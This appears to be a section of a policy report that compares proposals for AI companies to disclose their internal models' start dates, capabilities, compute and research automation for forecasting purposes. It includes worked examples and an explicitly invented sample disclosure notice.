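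OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 became public through a leak. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, says that the journalist Ed Zitron reported them and the Financial Times verified them. They show costs of $34 billion against revenue of $13.07 billion, with close to half of the costs going to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing power. Forecasters can use these figures, but OpenAI has no duty to stock market investors to update them.

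OpenAI may have told the SEC about GPT-6.1 Astra in a revised draft, since shelving a product can affect revenue. If so, the public can't read it yet. Even if OpenAI had been listed in September, it might not have had to announce the decision immediately. Listed American companies must report certain events, such as a bankruptcy or a change of auditor, within four business days, but cancelling a product isn't one of them. OpenAI could have waited for its next regular report, where it would have had more reason to explain the effect on sales than to publish the model's test scores.

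## Proposals for disclosure that forecasters could use

A company can comply with the state laws, the EU rules and securities law without telling the public when its staff started using a new model or how capable the model is. Several groups of researchers have proposed that companies disclose more about internal models. Most were concerned with safety, so their proposals only partly match what forecasters want.

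### Three gaps in the present rules

Kwon and Casper compared the EU rules, the California and New York laws and a bill in the US Senate, as they stood in January 2026. They found the same three gaps in all of them:

1. Unclear scope. The rules don't settle which internal uses count, as with California's undefined "extensively".
2. Fixed assessments of changing systems. A company may assess a model in January and then retrain it daily and connect it to new tools. By March the model could be much more capable, although the company considered each change too small to report.
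3. Unequal information. User reports, press coverage and independent tests tell regulators a good deal about a released model. For an internal model they depend on what the company discloses.

The last gap could undermine a strong power in the Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Energy Department officials could demand a model's code, training data and weights, but they would first have to know which company to ask. The penalty for refusing is a ban on release, which would not deter a company that plans to use the model only internally.

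Kwon and Casper give several reasons why the gaps persist. Lawmakers can't easily separate use from research, so a law may cover too much and burden ordinary experiments, or cover too little and let companies relabel use as research. Companies also have real trade secrets, and officials need secure facilities and expert staff to handle them. Competition also rewards companies for putting a strong model to work quickly, even if they haven't protected it well against theft.

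Kwon and Casper weigh several options, all with drawbacks. A rule could apply once a model does work the company relies on or gains access to sensitive infrastructure. This would target the risk well, but regulators would depend on the company's own description. A threshold based on the total computing a model has done since training would be easier to check, but it might cover harmless models and miss dangerous ones. Lawmakers could also require a new assessment when a model reaches a certain ability, or continuous logs that officials can inspect. Confidential reports could include the underlying test data instead of summaries. All of these measures would need penalties to work, and officials would still need whistleblowers to learn of many violations.

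These options would mainly inform regulators. The computing limit could also help forecasters if the regulator published the date each model exceeded it. That date would roughly mark the start of heavy internal use.

### Announcing that a capability exists

In *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (TIME, 2024), policy analyst Dean Ball and former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo proposed that a company tell the public when it first observes that a model has reached "a novel and major capability", as defined in the company's own safety plan. The company would disclose that it had the capability, but not how it got there. It could stay anonymous by announcing it through the federal AI Safety Institute, now CAISI. Ball and Kokotajlo had disagreed about SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, but they agreed that the public knew too little about what companies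 were building.

Forecasters would learn when a model reached a threshold well before its release, perhaps even before staff began to use it. But safety plans contain only a few thresholds, and companies define them differently. Anthropic's threshold for research automation is compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. A model meets OpenAI's "High" threshold if its effect is like giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. Even if both companies made an announcement on the same day, their models could differ greatly. A company could also improve its models for a long time between thresholds with nothing to announce.

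Ball and Kokotajlo also wanted companies to publish redacted safety cases for their internal models. A safety case is an argument that a model won't cause a catastrophe. A company can hardly make that argument without describing what the model can do, so forecasters might learn more from safety cases than from capability announcements. The other two measures in the TIME article were to protect whistleblowers and to have companies publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow. California has since protected whistleblowers, but it didn't adopt the proposal for capability announcements.

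### Measuring research automation

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics of how far AI has taken over AI research and what follows from it. They rate each metric for how easily a company could collect it and how sensitive the result would be. These five bear most directly on forecasting:

| Metric | Ease of collection | Sensitivity | Main weakness |
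|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on tests of AI research tasks | High | Low | Most tests cover only software engineering |
| Staff estimates of productivity gains | High | Low | Subjective |
| Computing's share of research spending | High | Moderate | Also rises with chip prices or larger training runs |
| How researchers spend their time | Moderate | Low to moderate | Also changes with company priorities |
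| Division of computing power among activities | Moderate to high | High | Companies may sort activities differently |

The two metrics with the lowest sensitivity are also among the least reliable. Companies already publish staff estimates, and METR gave these little weight when it studied Anthropic. Data on how a company divides its computing power would be much more useful. A shift in computing power from customers to AI agents working on the company's own research could be an early sign of automation. But publishing this data would also reveal the company's resources and strategy to competitors.

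Computing's share of research spending is easy to calculate:

share = research computing costs / total research costs × 100

Suppose a company spends $6 billion on computing for research and $2 billion on staff and everything else, so computing makes up 75 per cent of the total. If chip rental prices rise by 30 per cent and nothing else changes, the computing bill rises to $7.8 billion and computing's share to about 80 per cent, although AI does no more of the work than before. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading several metrics together.

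They also warn that the metrics could miss the most important change. AI might do nearly all of the research while one human task, such as choosing the overall direction, holds back progress. If AI then took over that task, progress could speed up dramatically, but the metrics would barely move.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since reported several measures like these, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). Neither has proposed a value at which it would limit automation. Such thresholds would matter more to a regulator than to a forecaster, who mainly needs the companies to keep publishing the same measures in the same way.

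### Reports every 90 days

Charnock and colleagues propose regular reports on internal models in four categories: capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. A company would report whenever its use of these models changed significantly, and at least every 90 days. The reports wouldn't depend on releases, so they would cover models that a company never sells.

The proposal applies to any model that does "privileged tasks", meaning work that shapes the company's research or infrastructure, even if customers can use the same model. This scope makes sense for safety, because a released model with access to the training code can also do damage. A forecaster would need the company to report released and unreleased models separately, since only the unreleased ones can show a lead over public models.

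Because some disclosures carry more risk than others, Charnock and colleagues would start with four items:

- which worrying behaviours the company monitors and how it plans to respond;
- broadly, how the capabilities of internal models differ from those of public ones;
- which safety measures apply to internal models;
- what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how.

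Forecasters would benefit most from the comparison with public models, but a company could provide it as a paragraph without a score. The full list does include scores on public tests of research ability, such as RE-Bench, which compares AI agents with human experts. The best models may score close to the maximum on some of these tests.

Charnock and colleagues also considered asking how long each model had been in use and the time horizons of its tasks, but they gave both lower priority than how the company uses and monitors its models. A forecaster would rank how long a model had been in use near the top.

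If reports are due only every 90 days, a company can announce a model before it has to report it. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it. If time horizons double every four months, they grow by about 27 per cent in six weeks. If staff had received the model ten days after a quarterly report, Anthropic could have announced it before the next one. The duty to report significant changes would close this gap, but the company decides what is significant. Quarterly reports on their own would help most with models that stay internal for a long time.

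Any regular schedule would still go further than Anthropic's proposed transparency law, under which companies would publish a system card when they deploy a new model or add a substantial capability to an existing one.

### Which of the five facts the proposals cover

| Fact | Ball and Kokotajlo | Chan and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence and start date | Date of a major new capability, perhaps without the company's name | No | Existence, but no start date |
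| Capability relative to public models | Only that a model passed a threshold | Scores on research tests | Scores and a broad comparison |
| Training compute | No | Company totals, not figures for each model | No |
| Division of computing power | No | Yes | Only the share of internal model use that runs on internally deployed models |
| Research automation | Only if the safety plan has a threshold for it | Yes, in detail | Tasks, autonomy and human review |

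Of the five facts, the three proposals combined would still leave out the date when staff first used each model and the training compute of individual models. Omitting the date is surprising, since it is easy to record and reveals little about how the company built the model. The proposals also share some ideas, since Kwon co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues, and Charnock and colleagues drew on both papers.

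### Objections to publication

Publication could make companies race. A company that learns its rival has moved much of its computing power into internal research may feel it has to do the same. Charnock and colleagues would try to avoid this by publishing only broad summaries and sending sensitive figures to regulators, but forecasters would then not get the figures they want. Charnock and colleagues consider the overall risk minimal because outsiders would oversee companies better, but that doesn't address how rivals would react. Secrecy can also encourage racing if companies overestimate each other. OpenAI was already telling investors how much computing power it thought Anthropic had.

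The trade-secret objection to disclosure is stronger for some facts than for others. News of a training run months before release could help competitors plan, and a detailed breakdown of computing power could reveal a company's strategy. Charnock and colleagues suggest telling auditors and regulators first and the public after a short delay. Ball and Kokotajlo propose keeping the method secret and publishing only the result. Because a score and a training compute figure together reveal how efficiently a company trains, a rule could require companies to publish the score promptly and the compute figure later, or only as a range.

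Security concerns apply most to the details that forecasters need least, such as how a company monitors its agents. Charnock and colleagues propose that companies share such details with trusted outsiders and publish more about how they train their models to behave well. Announcing a far better internal model could still attract thieves, because internal models, as Kwon and Casper note, may be more valuable than anything on the market. Delaying the announcement would reduce this risk if the company used the time to improve its security.

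The cost looks manageable for large developers. Research tests such as RE-Bench are difficult to run reliably, but companies already run many of them before a release. Charnock and colleagues expect the main expense to be setting up the system, including a list of all internal models, but they don't estimate the staff or money required. Anthropic spends billions of dollars on computing every quarter, so a short report is unlikely to strain its budget. Smaller developers could reasonably ask for an exemption like the one in the state laws.

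A company that knows which figures it must publish can try to improve them without improving what they are meant to measure. It could train models to do well on the chosen tests, or have engineers approve AI-written code after a quick glance and count it as reviewed. It might also avoid looking for problems that it would have to report. An outside evaluator with private tests could make the scores harder to manipulate, and a manipulated metric may stand out if the others don't move with it. Still, any fixed set of metrics will probably become less informative as companies adapt to it.

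Verifying what companies disclose is the hardest problem. Charnock and colleagues think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because their reports create a written record that others can use against them later. Anthropic's August Risk Report gives reason to doubt this, since METR could tell that the public version understated the research speed-up only because it had also read the private one. Chan and colleagues suggest that outside organisations collect the data themselves, using standard methods. Kwon and Casper point to precedents for closer supervision. American nuclear regulators keep inspectors at power plants, and drug companies submit trial plans and results before a product goes on sale.

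An auditor could easily use access logs to check when staff first used a model, but would need the model itself to confirm a test score. To verify claims about research automation, the auditor would also need a shared definition of what counts as AI doing the work.

### Between publication and secrecy

Governments can publish some of the information developers report and keep the rest confidential. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers report safety-critical information to government, industry and civil society. A rule could give each audience a different level of detail. The public could get a useful part of the information in several ways.

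Delayed release works better for start dates than for test scores. A test score loses value as newer models appear, but if companies published start dates six months late, forecasters could still tell whether the lead had grown from two months to six.

Companies can report ranges that keep exact figures private but are still more precise than public estimates. If a company reported that it trained a model with 1–3 × 10^27 FLOP, the top of the range would be three times the bottom, compared with nine times for estimates that Epoch AI labels "Confident". For time horizons, each range could cover one doubling, such as 4–8 hours, so forecasters could track when the company moved from one range to the next.

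Pooling means that a regulator publishes a total or average for several companies. Chan and colleagues suggest industry-wide totals or averages for governments that collect sensitive metrics. The difficulty is that there are so few frontier developers. Suppose five companies report the share of their research computing that AI agents use:

| Company (invented) | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
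| Share used by agents | 10% | 12% | 12% | 14% | 52% |

The simple average is 20 per cent, which describes none of the companies. If A, B, C and D have already published their own figures, anyone can work out E's:

5 × 20 − (10 + 12 + 12 + 14) = 52

With only two companies in the pool, each could calculate the other's figure from its own and the average. A change in membership can also reveal a company's figure. If a sixth company joined, the other five companies' shares stayed the same and the average fell from 20 to 18 per cent, the newcomer's share would be (6 × 18) − (5 × 20), or 8 per cent.

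If the companies keep their figures secret, pooling can hide the one a forecaster most needs. To predict when AI will first do most of the research at any company, a forecaster needs E's figure, but the pooled data in this example would show only a median of 12 per cent, which suggests that automation is at an early stage everywhere. A regulator could publish the highest value without naming the company, though with only five candidates, outsiders might guess which it was. They might also guess which company was behind the anonymous announcements that Ball and Kokotajlo proposed.

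Vetted researchers could read a company's confidential data and publish their conclusions, roughly as METR did in its study of Anthropic. This can produce better conclusions than a list of unexplained figures, but others can't repeat the analysis, and the company may control what the researchers publish.

Any of these designs can include independent checks. An auditor could confirm that a company's figure falls within a published range without revealing the figure, or check that a regulator included every company in an average. A few checked ranges would probably be more useful to forecasters than many exact figures that nobody outside the company had examined.

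### A sample quarterly notice

A useful notice could fit on one page. The example below combines the first-use dates with ranges and outside checks. The developer, Larkspur AI, and all the numbers are invented. The notice reports time horizons at an 80 per cent success rate, which are shorter than those at 50 per cent and so stay within the range of existing tests for longer.

| Item | Larkspur AI, 1 January to 31 March 2027 (invented) |
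|---|---|
| Model A | First staff use 1 May 2026; release 1 July 2026; time horizon 1 hour |
| Model B | First staff use 1 September 2026; release 1 December 2026; time horizon 2 hours |
| Model C | First staff use 1 January 2027; no release yet; time horizon 3.5–4.5 hours |
| Training compute of Model C | 1–3 × 10^27 FLOP |
| Computing power used for research | 60–70%, with the rest for customers |
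| AI agents' share of research computing | 20–25%, up from 10–15% the previous quarter |
| Changes to training code that a human expert reviewed | 55–65%, down from 75–85% |
| Outside checks | An evaluator measured the time horizons; an auditor compared the dates and computing figures with company records |

Public data alone would show the time horizon doubling from one hour to two in the five months between the releases of Models A and B. The first-use dates show a doubling every four months inside the company, first from A to B and then, roughly, from B to C. The public trend is slower because Larkspur kept Model B internal for a month longer than Model A.

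| Forecast input | Public data only | With the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Best time horizon | 2 hours | About 4 hours |
| Doubling time | 5 months | About 4 months |
| Internal lead | Unknown | 2 months for A, 3 for B, at least 3 for C |
| Date of a 16-hour time horizon | March 2028, at release | September 2027, inside the company |

The public forecast starts at two hours in December 2026 and adds three doublings of five months each. The internal forecast starts at about four hours in January 2027 and adds two doublings of four months each. If the doubling time is kept at four months, the range in Model C's time horizon puts the internal date between early August and late September 2027.

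The forecast of when customers get the model wouldn't have to change. If the lead kept growing by a month with each model, Larkspur would hold the 16-hour model for six months and release it in March 2028, as the public trend predicts. Forecasters would use the notice to correct their estimate of when the model first exists, which matters more for forecasting research automation.

The remaining figures would change the forecast less directly. The training compute would let forecasters check how much of Model C's improvement might come from a larger training run. The growing share of research computing used by agents would be a reason to expect faster progress but wouldn't show how much faster. The fall in human review could mean that engineers trusted the AI's code more or that they couldn't keep up with it.

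Three models from one company are also too few to establish a trend. Forecasters would benefit mainly from a series of notices that several companies prepared in the same way.

OpenAI would have had to list GPT-6.1 Astra in such a notice if its staff had used the model for work, even though the company never released it. A rule based on staff use might not have covered Astra if OpenAI had only tested it. Companies would also have to list each model they had finished training but not put to use.
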